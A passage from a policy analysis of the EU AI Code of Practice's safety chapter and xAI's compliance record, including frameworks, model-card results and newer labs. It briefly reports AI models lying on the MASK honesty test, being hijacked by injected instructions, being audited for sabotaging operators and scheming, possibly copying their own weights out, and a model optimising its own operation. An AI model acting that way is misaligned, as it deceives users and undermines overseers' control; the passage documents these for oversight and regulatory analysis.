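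The lab also promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test the model or publish what they find. In return, evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the lab's published disclosure procedure. That procedure cannot allow the lab to delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The chapter does not specify who decides whether the exception applies, so the lab would presumably make the first decision.

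### Deciding whether to go ahead

The lab then uses its results to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable (Commitment 4). It must include a safety margin in case the model improves after the tests, the testers missed some of its abilities, or users break the safeguards. The chapter does not set the size of this margin. Under METR's eight-hour tier for cyberattacks, for instance, a cautious lab might apply the stricter safeguards once a model can solve six-hour challenges.

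The lab may proceed with developing, releasing, or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or soon will be, the lab has to act before it continues, for example by holding the model back, restricting it, or withdrawing it from the market. The lab then adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

Some of these safeguards shape how the model behaves and who can use it (Commitment 5). The lab can filter the training data, monitor what users ask for, train the model to refuse certain requests, or open access in stages. It can choose among these methods, but the safeguards must be robust against attempts to break them, including by retraining the model. A lab that publishes its weights will find this standard much harder to meet.

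Other safeguards protect the model from theft (Commitment 6). The lab must set a Security Goal stating which attackers it intends to withstand. At a minimum, these include an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and good hacking infrastructure. They also include insiders, a category that covers an AI model trying to copy itself out. The lab must also consider any other attackers it expects. For a leading lab, these should include foreign intelligence services, though the chapter doesn't name them.

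Appendix 4 lists protections such as encryption, background checks on staff and a register of every device that stores the weights. A lab may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment ends when the lab publishes the model's weights. It also does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so fewer labs have to guard their weights under this commitment as open models improve.

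### Reporting, responsibility and incidents

By the time the lab releases the model, it must give the AI Office a Model Report (Commitment 7). In the report, the lab must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer be acceptable. It must also describe the safeguards, their limitations, and how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. The report includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins.

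The report must also contain all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder for a lab to show only the answers that look good. The lab may black out passages only if national security law requires it.

Under the chapter, a lab can release a model without the AI Office's approval of the report. It can send the report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification for proceeding and any information about major changes in the risks. The AI Office may therefore not see the full test results until the public is already using the model.

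The lab must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

Commitment 8 requires the lab to assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A lab is presumed to meet this requirement if a board committee does the overseeing, the executives who run research and products own the risks those activities create, an executive who does not run them, such as a chief risk officer, does the monitoring, and an internal audit function provides assurance. All of them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The lab must also promote a healthy risk culture, for instance by not punishing employees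 who report dangers to the authorities.

The requirements are lighter for smaller labs, which can put a single board member in charge of oversight, send a less detailed Model Report, and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. This could matter for newer labs with a powerful model and few staff, but a company of xAI's size is unlikely to qualify.

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly:

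| Harm | Deadline after the lab learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

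A lab must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The chapter states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Finally, Commitment 10 requires the lab to keep records of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. The lab must also publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". CSET objects that this greatly reduces public scrutiny. The objection is fair, since the lab makes the first judgement about what is necessary. The AI Office can see far more than a researcher checking whether xAI has kept its commitments.

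### One release with dates

Suppose xAI trains a new model called Alder. The model and the events in the table are invented. For simplicity, suppose also that xAI has no Framework yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the four-week period for confirming a Framework starts with the notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Rule |
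|---|---|---|
| Monday 11 January | xAI notifies the Commission about Alder | Article 52 of the Act |
| Thursday 4 February | xAI confirms its Framework | Within four weeks of the notice (by 8 February) and at least two weeks before release (by 16 February) |
| Thursday 11 February | Last day to give the AI Office the Framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| Tuesday 2 March | xAI releases Alder and sends the Model Report | Report due by release, or by 23 March with an accepted delay |
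| Thursday 15 April | xAI learns that criminals used Alder to break into a logistics company | The incident clock starts |
| Tuesday 20 April | Last day for the initial incident report | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Tuesday 18 May | Next update due, if the initial report went in on 20 April | At least every four weeks |
| Thursday 3 June | xAI resolves the incident | The clock for the final report starts |
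| Monday 2 August | Last day for the final incident report | 60 days after resolution |

Both time limits for confirming the Framework apply, so xAI has to meet the earlier one, which here is 8 February. If xAI brought the release forward to 16 February, the two-week limit would require it to confirm the Framework by 2 February.

The table leaves out the external evaluators, whose work would have to start early. A public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, even if xAI picks its evaluators immediately. To finish by 2 March, xAI would have to open the call around 5 January, before it had notified the Commission. It could overlap the search with some of the testing, or give evaluators less time and defend that choice, but February would still be too late to start considering outside testing.

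The reporting deadline also depends on the type of harm. If the break-in had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, xAI would have had to report it by 17 April. Whatever the target, xAI would also have to consider whether the attack undermined its reasons for thinking Alder's risks were acceptable. If it did, xAI would have to update the Model Report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update. Without an earlier update, a new report would normally be due by 2 September, six months after the first.

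If an outside evaluator told xAI on 7 June about another way to misuse Alder, xAI could normally delay publication only until 19 July, not counting public holidays.

### Whether a lab can set itself an easy test

The chapter fixes most of the procedure but much less of the standard that a model has to meet.

| Subject | What the chapter fixes | What the lab decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The four compulsory ones | Which others count as systemic |
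| Tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, at least one not yet reached | Where each tier lies and which safeguards it calls for |
| Acceptable risk | A decision before release, with a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable and how wide the margin is |
| Tests | Quality standards and, normally, external evaluators | Which tests to run and how to score them |
| Reports | Contents and deadlines | How much justification is adequate and whether the public needs a summary |

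The chapter's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at the time. A lab decides for itself where the forefront is, but it must be able to explain its choice to the AI Office. A lab that tested less than its competitors would be easy to criticise. If all the leading labs tested badly, the AI Office would have weaker grounds for criticism, although it could still point to better methods in published research.

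The drafters defended this flexibility in the chapter's recitals, the introductory statements that explain its aims. They wrote that the best ways to make models safe were still an open question and that the rules should encourage labs to improve on current methods. In their view, if a lab could show that more efficient methods were at least as safe, other labs should consider adopting them. They also wanted scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk.

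The case for leaving specifics out of the code is strong for tests. If the drafters had written a list of benchmarks into the code in July 2025, the leading models might have scored near the top on many of them within a year, and a lab could have trained its models to do well on the rest. The case is weaker for how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on what a society will tolerate, which better testing methods won't determine.

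Signatories accept that everyone should interpret the chapter's commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. A risk tier that satisfied the wording but could never trigger a safeguard would be hard to reconcile with that purpose.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the code still gives labs too much discretion. They must justify their criteria for accepting risk, but they have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. Many of the choices behind a safety claim are value judgements that look like technical methods, and outsiders can't contest these judgements if they don't recognise them.

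Her clearest example comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, which left it unclear whether the model was unable or unwilling to do it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, so it assumed the model was capable. A lab that ran the same test on the same model but counted refusals as failures would record the model as less capable, and could land below its own tier.

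The chapter partly guards against this trick. It requires that testing teams have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and the resources to find and correct refusals that might artificially lower the results. Martino Lena's wider point still holds, because no appendix can anticipate every choice of this kind.

A lab could do more by setting the tier itself very high. Suppose its first cyber tier covers only models that can shut down a national power grid without human help. The lab can build a test for that, and its current model would surely fail it, so the model would need no special safeguards. The AI Office could reply that the tier is not appropriate and that the lab has not shown how it keeps the risk acceptable. But it would have to argue the point, because the chapter sets no numerical threshold.

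METR also says in its template that the code does not prescribe the template's tiers or safeguards, and that these safeguards may not be sufficient. For harmful manipulation, it left a note that developers should define a measurable tier. By November, METR had added that it did not consider its example state of the art or think that it reduced risks to acceptable levels. A lab that copied the example could therefore fall short of Commitment 1, which requires a state-of-the-art Framework.

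Labs must set their thresholds in advance, which CSET sees as an important limit on their discretion because a lab then can't adjust its tolerance to suit a model it is keen to release. This slightly overstates the limit, since a lab may update its Framework and the chapter sets no waiting period between an update and a release. xAI could raise a tier on a Monday, release Alder on the Tuesday and still have several days to show the AI Office the new text. It would have to give the AI Office its reasons, but the AI Office might learn of the change only after the release.

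Still, CSET considers the code an improvement on earlier practice. It cites assessments from before the code which found that almost no leading lab had defined acceptable-risk thresholds, and that fewer than half of the firms reviewed did substantive testing for large-scale dangers. The Seoul summit pledge of May 2024 had also let companies set their own thresholds. A signatory of the safety chapter can choose an easy test, but it must have one and disclose it to the regulator.

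Much therefore depends on how closely the AI Office examines the reports it receives. If it only files them, the critics will be right about self-set thresholds. The chapter's drafters anticipated this problem. In a statement published with the chapter, they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and set up a team to follow developments in frontier AI. The civil-society letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026 called for the Commission to follow its information requests with stronger measures where necessary, from conducting its own evaluations to removing models from the market.

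### Making the text more definite

The drafters expected the AI Office to supplement the code with guidance between revisions. Some of that work now happens in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* covers the taskforce's meeting of 17 July 2026.

The meeting dealt with "marginal-risk" clauses, which some labs might use to get around their own thresholds on the grounds that if a competitor has already released a dangerous model, one more adds little to the danger. CADE, a digital-policy project, describes these clauses as covering cases where a lab considers advancing its models' capabilities in response to competitors' potentially unsafe systems. Its second account, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, describes the lab as changing its safety approach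 instead. A lab could do one without the other, so the scope of these clauses is not quite clear.

According to both accounts, the AI Office said that labs should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This fills a gap, because the chapter does not mention marginal risk. The only comparison with other models it allows is through the "similarly safe or safer" rule, which requires the reference model to be safe as far as the lab can tell. A marginal-risk clause would let a lab compare its model with a competitor's unsafe one. The AI Office could have rejected such clauses outright, since signatories promise to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, but it did not. Neither account explains what counts as exceptional.

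The AI Office also presented ways to learn from how people use a model after release, which can reveal risks that earlier tests missed. The presentation gives labs a better idea of what the AI Office expects from monitoring, though CADE mentions no minimum amount of data or fixed method.

The guidance on Commitment 8 is more detailed. On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret that commitment and what labs should do first. It concentrates on how to divide responsibilities, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and covers resources and risk culture more briefly.

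The report interprets the text as a lawyer would, from its ordinary meaning, the surrounding rules and its purpose. It also considers proportionality and the EU principle that a rule should have practical effect. It then compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the results to set priorities and write a detailed checklist for the division of responsibilities.

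A checklist makes it harder for a lab to treat a completed organisation chart as sufficient. xAI could go through the checklist before the AI Office does. The report interprets the chapter but doesn't amend it, so a lab could probably defend a different arrangement. The report also clarifies who is accountable for a risk, which was never the most disputed part of the chapter, but the lab still decides how much risk that person may accept.

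The European AI Office may turn to outside testing next. It has invited sign-ups for a workshop on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models, which presumably means outside evaluators working inside a lab. The chapter entitles evaluators to "adequate" access, and it would help both labs and evaluators to agree on what that includes.

Martino Lena wants the next revision of the code to go further by having the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where labs have to make value judgements. Each lab would record what it decided at each point and why. Labs could still make different choices, but the AI Office could compare them and spot a lab whose tests were unusually easy. The new requirements would apply to xAI only if it also signed the revised code.

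## What xAI declined, and what it has done since

On 31 July 2025, two days before the AI Act's duties for model providers took effect, xAI announced on X that it would sign the safety chapter. It wrote that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the rules were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were clearly an over-reach (quoted in Shah, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, Reuters).

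xAI named no specific requirement. It also mentioned the Act and the code together, so its complaint may concern the law as well as the two chapters it turned down.

xAI's complaint fits the copyright chapter better than the transparency chapter. The copyright chapter's rules on crawlers limit how a lab can gather training data. The Act already requires much the same documentation as the transparency chapter, even from labs that didn't sign, so by declining that chapter xAI avoided only a few fixed terms, such as the 14-day limit for answering customers.

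### What xAI still owes

xAI still has to show the European Commission, by means other than the code, that it meets the transparency and copyright duties of Article 53. If xAI has written a gap analysis, it would have gone to the AI Office, and its copyright policy doesn't have to be public either. The lack of a public document therefore says little about whether xAI has met either duty.

The summary of training content is different because it must be public, and xAI would have had to publish one even if it had signed all three chapters. Maynard's tracker showed that xAI had not filed a summary on the official template by mid-2026, though it may have done so since.

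xAI did publish a short data disclosure for California, at the end of its framework of December 2025. In it, xAI (2025) lists public internet data, data from third parties, users and contractors, and data it generated itself. It puts the total at trillions to tens of trillions of tokens and states that it has the necessary rights, partly because it bought or licensed some datasets. It names no dataset, website or seller. A publisher who wanted to know whether Grok had trained on its articles would learn nothing from this.

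xAI's later descriptions are shorter. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company still listed users and contractors among its sources of pre-training data. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it listed only public, third-party and internally generated data. Readers can't tell whether xAI stopped pre-training on users' data or only stopped mentioning it.

### The lawsuit over California's disclosure law

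xAI wrote the disclosure to comply with AB 2013, a California law that has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. It had sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, the day before the date on the disclosure.

xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that training datasets are valuable because they are secret, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains its two main constitutional claims. One is that the law forces xAI to reveal trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and the other is that it compels speech in violation of the First. Sokhansanj considers the law modest on its face and notes that California had not yet enforced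 it.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal in Los Angeles refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

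xAI appealed. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its view that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom". The appeal was still pending in July, when CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected an opinion later in the year. CAIDP, a digital-policy group, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

American constitutional arguments won't help xAI in Europe, where the Act also requires a public summary. But the case makes its 2025 statement more credible, because paying lawyers to fight a disclosure duty much like the European one shows more commitment than a post on X. xAI also published a disclosure during the case, and may well do the same in Europe, with as little detail as the AI Office will accept.

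### Three frameworks in ten months

The safety chapter requires a Framework, and xAI has published three versions since it announced that it would sign. The first, dated 20 August 2025, replaced a draft that xAI (2025) had issued in February. In the August version, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI built this test with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.
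- It must lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of 1,000 questions. MASK compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally.

An outsider could at least check these numbers against published results. But the first condition measures how well the safeguards work, and the second how honest the model is. Neither measures a dangerous capability, so neither is a risk tier in the chapter's sense. The second condition is also lax, since a model could lie 49 per cent of the time and still pass.

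The code requires measurable thresholds for each systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares xAI's August framework with that requirement. xAI had no threshold for cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, or manipulation. It relied on its models' ordinary refusals to prevent cyberattacks, because outside tests had found the models less capable than a human professional. For nuclear weapons, it relied on government secrecy and control of the materials.

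xAI also left itself a way around its limits. It wrote that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified.

The second version, from 30 December 2025, kept both limits and the exception. xAI wrote it to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and adopted that law's definition of a catastrophe: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. In August, xAI had set the threshold for human harm at more than 100 deaths. Neither version mentions the EU code, so it is hard to credit xAI's signature for them.

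The third version (xAI, 2026) differs from the earlier two and is dated 30 June 2026, about a month before the Commission gained its power to fine. xAI credits the safety chapter in footnotes for some terminology and for the choice of four main risks, which now include manipulation. The steps for analysing a risk follow the chapter closely. xAI also promises a margin of safety and a full assessment at least once a year. Its Security Goal now covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers, whereas in August 2025 xAI claimed protection only against "a motivated non-state actor".

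However, the two numerical limits no longer appear. xAI writes that it reviews risk tiers for each category of systemic risk, but it doesn't publish them, though they may be in the unredacted copy for the AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, by comparison, has a section on tiers for the same four risks. xAI also dropped an earlier promise that employees could report departures from the framework anonymously and with protection from retaliation. Its framework has no heading for independent external assessors, while METR's example framework does.

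The June version is much closer to the code than the first two, but outsiders can check less of it.

### Model cards and xAI's own limits

On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI states that it publishes a detailed model card for each of its frontier models. A model card reports test results to the public and is not the Model Report that the safety chapter requires, although the two should overlap.

The cards from 2025 and 2026 allow a comparison with the honesty limit:

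| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Test | Compared with the 50 per cent limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | MASK | Under |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK | Over |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK | Over without reasoning |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK | Just under |
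| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK | Under |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | No published limit |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1.9% | MASK-Rectified | No published limit |

xAI exceeded the limit six days after publishing it. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company explained that it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concerns. In the same card it noted that customers could use the model for general chat. xAI can argue that its exception for beneficial releases covered this case. It is also unclear whether this weaker model was in the systemic-risk class, so the release may not have broken the safety chapter. Still, the limit evidently did not decide whether xAI released a model.

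Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning first. xAI reported in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that an instruction to be truthful lowered the rate from 63 to 54 per cent, still above the limit. xAI had written in its August framework that it gives its models such an instruction. In the model card, it reported both that it had done so and that the deployed system prompt contained no explicit instruction against deception.

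The later improvement is hard to interpret. For Grok 4.20, xAI used a modified version of MASK but reported the same 43 per cent for Grok 4 as on the original test, so part of the difference may come from the change of test. For Grok 4.5, it switched to its own MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. The correction is reasonable, but it means the new figures can't be compared with the old limit. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) calls the result a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

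There is less evidence on the biology and chemistry limit. xAI reported that Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3 per cent of restricted biology questions and none of those on chemistry. When testers added a prompt injection, text meant to trick the system, the filter missed 20 per cent of the biology questions and 12 per cent of those on chemistry. xAI never said whether the 5 per cent limit applies under attack, and the model may refuse some questions that get past the filter. xAI reported that Grok 4.5, with all its safeguards, refused 97.9 per cent of dangerous biology questions and 96.7 per cent of those on chemistry. Those results would meet the old limit if the tests are comparable.

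xAI also admitted a mistake in the Grok 4.1 card. Its earlier cards had presented refusal results as covering six languages, but xAI had tested only the English prompts. Grok 4 had answered about 0 per cent of harmful requests in English. Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 per cent across all six languages. It is to xAI's credit that it disclosed the error, which is the kind of mistake that the chapter's testing rules and outside evaluators should catch.

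### Which risks the cards cover

In August 2025, xAI tested Grok 4's knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, and its ability to persuade, but not its radiological or nuclear capabilities. xAI was most concerned about biology. According to its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the API version scored 60 per cent on a test of practical virology, where human experts score about 22 per cent. In response, xAI added filters on specific topics, such as how to obtain or modify dangerous pathogens.

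The Grok 4.20 card of April 2026 has the broadest coverage of the four compulsory risks. xAI added an automated audit of how the model behaves under pressure, including whether it sabotages its operators, and let unnamed outside evaluators test an early version of the model for deception and scheming.

The card also shows that Grok 4.20 carried out 30 per cent of harmful tasks on a test of AI agents, compared with 14 per cent for Grok 4. Attackers hijacked it through injected instructions in 33 per cent of attempts, up from 2 per cent.

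xAI's June 2026 framework lists manipulation and loss of control among its four main risks, but the model cards xAI published after adopting it cover those two risks less than earlier cards did. The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 contain no manipulation test or alignment audit, and they address loss of control only indirectly, by covering honesty and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

xAI does report how well these models help with AI research, but as a selling point. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company describes how an early version of the model spent five hours trying to speed up its own operation. It worked through 297 possible improvements, and three of its changes now run in the live product. An AI that helps to improve itself is an obvious subject for a loss-of-control assessment. xAI may have made one and given it only to the AI Office.

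In the same card, xAI states that Grok 4.6 scores below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The June 2026 framework that xAI cites contains no such thresholds.

### Why the release date of Grok 4 matters

xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote on 17 July. The card followed more than a month later. If Grok 4 was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, xAI has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. The card states that customers in the EU had access by 20 August but not when that access began, so the extension is likely but not certain.

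xAI therefore published its August framework and the Grok 4 card well before the law required them for that model. Signing may have prompted this, but so may the public criticism in July or the promise xAI had made in February to update its draft.

xAI could try to claim the 2027 deadline for some later models by arguing that they are versions of Grok 4. It dates the start of training for Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 to the same month, September 2024. That argument can't work for Grok 4.5, which xAI describes as the first release in a new family.

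xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), six days before the date on its card. The delay doesn't show a breach of the chapter, because xAI could have sent the Model Report to the AI Office on time.

### Comparing the record with the ten commitments

| Commitment | What xAI has made public | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Three versions, the latest without numerical limits | Risk tiers and forecasts of when a model will reach them |
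| 2. Identifying risks | All four compulsory risks since June 2026 | Its risk scenarios and any further risks it identified |
| 3. Analysing risks | Benchmark results | Estimates of likelihood and severity, and evaluators' full findings |
| 4. Accepting risks | Two limits until June 2026, then a general promise | Current criteria, the safety margin and the reasons for each decision |
| 5. Safeguards | Refusal training, filters and some results under attack | Most of the evidence that they are robust |
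| 6. Security | Types of attacker and general measures | The full Security Goal and proof that xAI meets it |
| 7. Model Reports | Model cards | The reports themselves |
| 8. Responsibility | A reference to "risk owners" | Who they are and what resources they have |
| 9. Incidents | A promise to meet legal reporting deadlines | Any reports |
| 10. Records | Frameworks and cards | Internal records |

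The third column is long mainly because the chapter requires companies to report a lot to the AI Office but little to the public. The public record would look much the same whether xAI was meeting every commitment or neglecting several.

The public record shows some progress on incident reporting. In August 2025, xAI wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat if it decided this was warranted. Since June 2026, it has promised to give the authorities a copy of any legally required incident report by the deadline.

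xAI has published less evidence of the independent testing that the chapter normally requires for each systemic risk. For Grok 4.6, it gave outside evaluators a version without restrictions and reports that they confirmed its results on hacking. Scale AI, a data and testing company, measured how often the model refused nuclear and radiological requests. The card mentions no outside test of manipulation or loss of control. xAI may have commissioned such tests without publishing them, or relied on one of the chapter's exemptions.

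Staffing is another weak point. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) relays a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Commitment 8 requires enough staff for the work, and it is hard to see how so few people could have carried out the chapter's full procedure for a model of Grok's size.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with an F overall and a D for its safety framework. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale AI risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on public evidence and a survey, which xAI did not return. It concluded that xAI's thresholds were effectively non-binding because no procedure connected a breach to the decision to release. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 supports that conclusion.

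The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, so its grades don't reflect xAI's new framework. That framework allows a model's release only if the risk is acceptable, which answers the criticism on paper. It is still unknown whether xAI would hold back a model, and without published thresholds, outsiders couldn't tell if xAI had broken the rule.

Signing more of the code doesn't guarantee a better public safety record. Mistral, which the Commission lists as a signatory with no restriction, came last in the same index, with an F for its framework.

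### Who the signatory is now

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026), and the business now uses the name SpaceXAI. According to the Grok 4.5 card, this is only a trading name of XAI LLC, and xAI also issued the June 2026 framework in the name of XAI LLC.

The signature most likely still binds XAI LLC. A company doesn't normally shed its commitments when its owner changes, and the Commission has kept xAI on its page since the acquisition. But the page gives only the name "xAI", so it doesn't show which legal entity signed in 2025.

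SpaceX's acquisition of xAI may matter more for fines than for the signature. The maximum fine rises with a provider's worldwide turnover, and no case has tested whether that turnover would include SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites. If it did, the maximum fine would be far higher than for xAI alone.

Whether xAI joined the Signatory Taskforce is also unconfirmed. The Commission lists the members in a separate document, the Vademecum, and xAI doesn't mention the taskforce in its frameworks or model cards. Membership would give xAI a say in interpreting the safety chapter.

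### Whether the signature covers the Grok image scandal

In late 2025 and early 2026, many X users used Grok to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed. Vergnolle cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. Anyone judging xAI's signature has to ask whether the safety chapter should have prevented this.

The chapter probably covers little of the scandal. xAI could argue that such images aren't a systemic risk. Grok's language model also relies on a separate tool, Grok Imagine, to make the images, according to the Grok 4.20 card. If the image model behind that tool is below the systemic-risk threshold, the chapter doesn't bind xAI for it and would apply only to the language model's part in passing on the request.

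The duty to report serious incidents is a better fit, because it covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, even if the model led to them only indirectly. xAI may have had to file such a report, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

The more direct route is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires X to identify and reduce the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and argues that they should have because Grok is either part of X or closely tied to it. In early December 2026, the Commission's investigation under the Act was still open. A separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the same week.

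The scandal is strong evidence about how xAI managed an obvious danger, but weak evidence that it broke the safety chapter.

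## Newer labs that have not signed

Five well-known newer labs were not on the European Commission's list of signatories on 9 September 2026: Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. None of them is known to have refused to sign, whereas Meta, a much older company, refused and gave reasons. Safe Superintelligence has no model for the code to cover, and Reflection had none until October. Thinking Machines has a model and says it isn't a signatory, but doesn't explain why. DeepSeek and Moonshot, both Chinese, seem to have said nothing publicly about the code.

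### Safe Superintelligence has nothing to document

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026). They announced at the start that their only product would be a safe AI far more capable than people.

SSI still had no product in July 2026, when Nvidia bought a substantial stake in it (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). A month later, Globes reported talk of a first release (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026), but there is no sign that one followed.

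The duties in Article 53 begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, which SSI has not yet done. It could still sign, since the code is open to future providers, but it would have nothing to document. Its absence from the list therefore reflects its business plan and isn't evidence of its opinion of the code.

That could change within a year. SSI expects Nvidia's money to increase its computing power tenfold in twelve months, which might be enough to train a model past the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. This duty may not apply to a lab with no plans to sell in Europe, because the Act defines a provider by what it puts on the EU market and exempts research. The AI Office might therefore not hear about an SSI model until SSI plans a European release.

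### What the Act asks of a foreign lab that gives its models away

The other four newer labs are all based outside the EU, and all let anyone download their models' weights. The Act counts a direct download as one way of placing a model on the market, so a lab can become a provider without a European office or any paying European customers.

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative has to:

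- check that the provider has written its technical documentation and met its other duties
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years
- answer the AI Office's requests and cooperate with it
- end the arrangement if it believes the provider is breaking the Act, and tell the AI Office why.

The last duty gives the representative its own reason to look at what the lab is doing. The public can often see who the representative is, because the template for training-data summaries (European Commission, 2025) has a field for the representative's name.

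A lab that releases a model under a free and open-source licence may not need a representative. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, such a release exempts the lab from this duty and from the documentation duties, leaving only the copyright policy and the training summary.

None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. Published weights can replace some of the documentation, but they don't stop a criminal from using the model in a cyberattack. They arguably make this easier, since users can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the lab can't monitor its use or take it back. The Act's recitals state that transparency and an open licence are not enough to exempt such a model from the rules.

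For an open-weight lab, the computing power it used for training can therefore make the difference between two duties and the full set.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. For most of its first year and a half, the lab offered only other companies' models. Its first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025 and lets developers fine-tune open-weight models on their own data, according to Contrary Research. Because customers were adapting existing models, Tinker alone would not normally have made the lab the provider of a general-purpose model.

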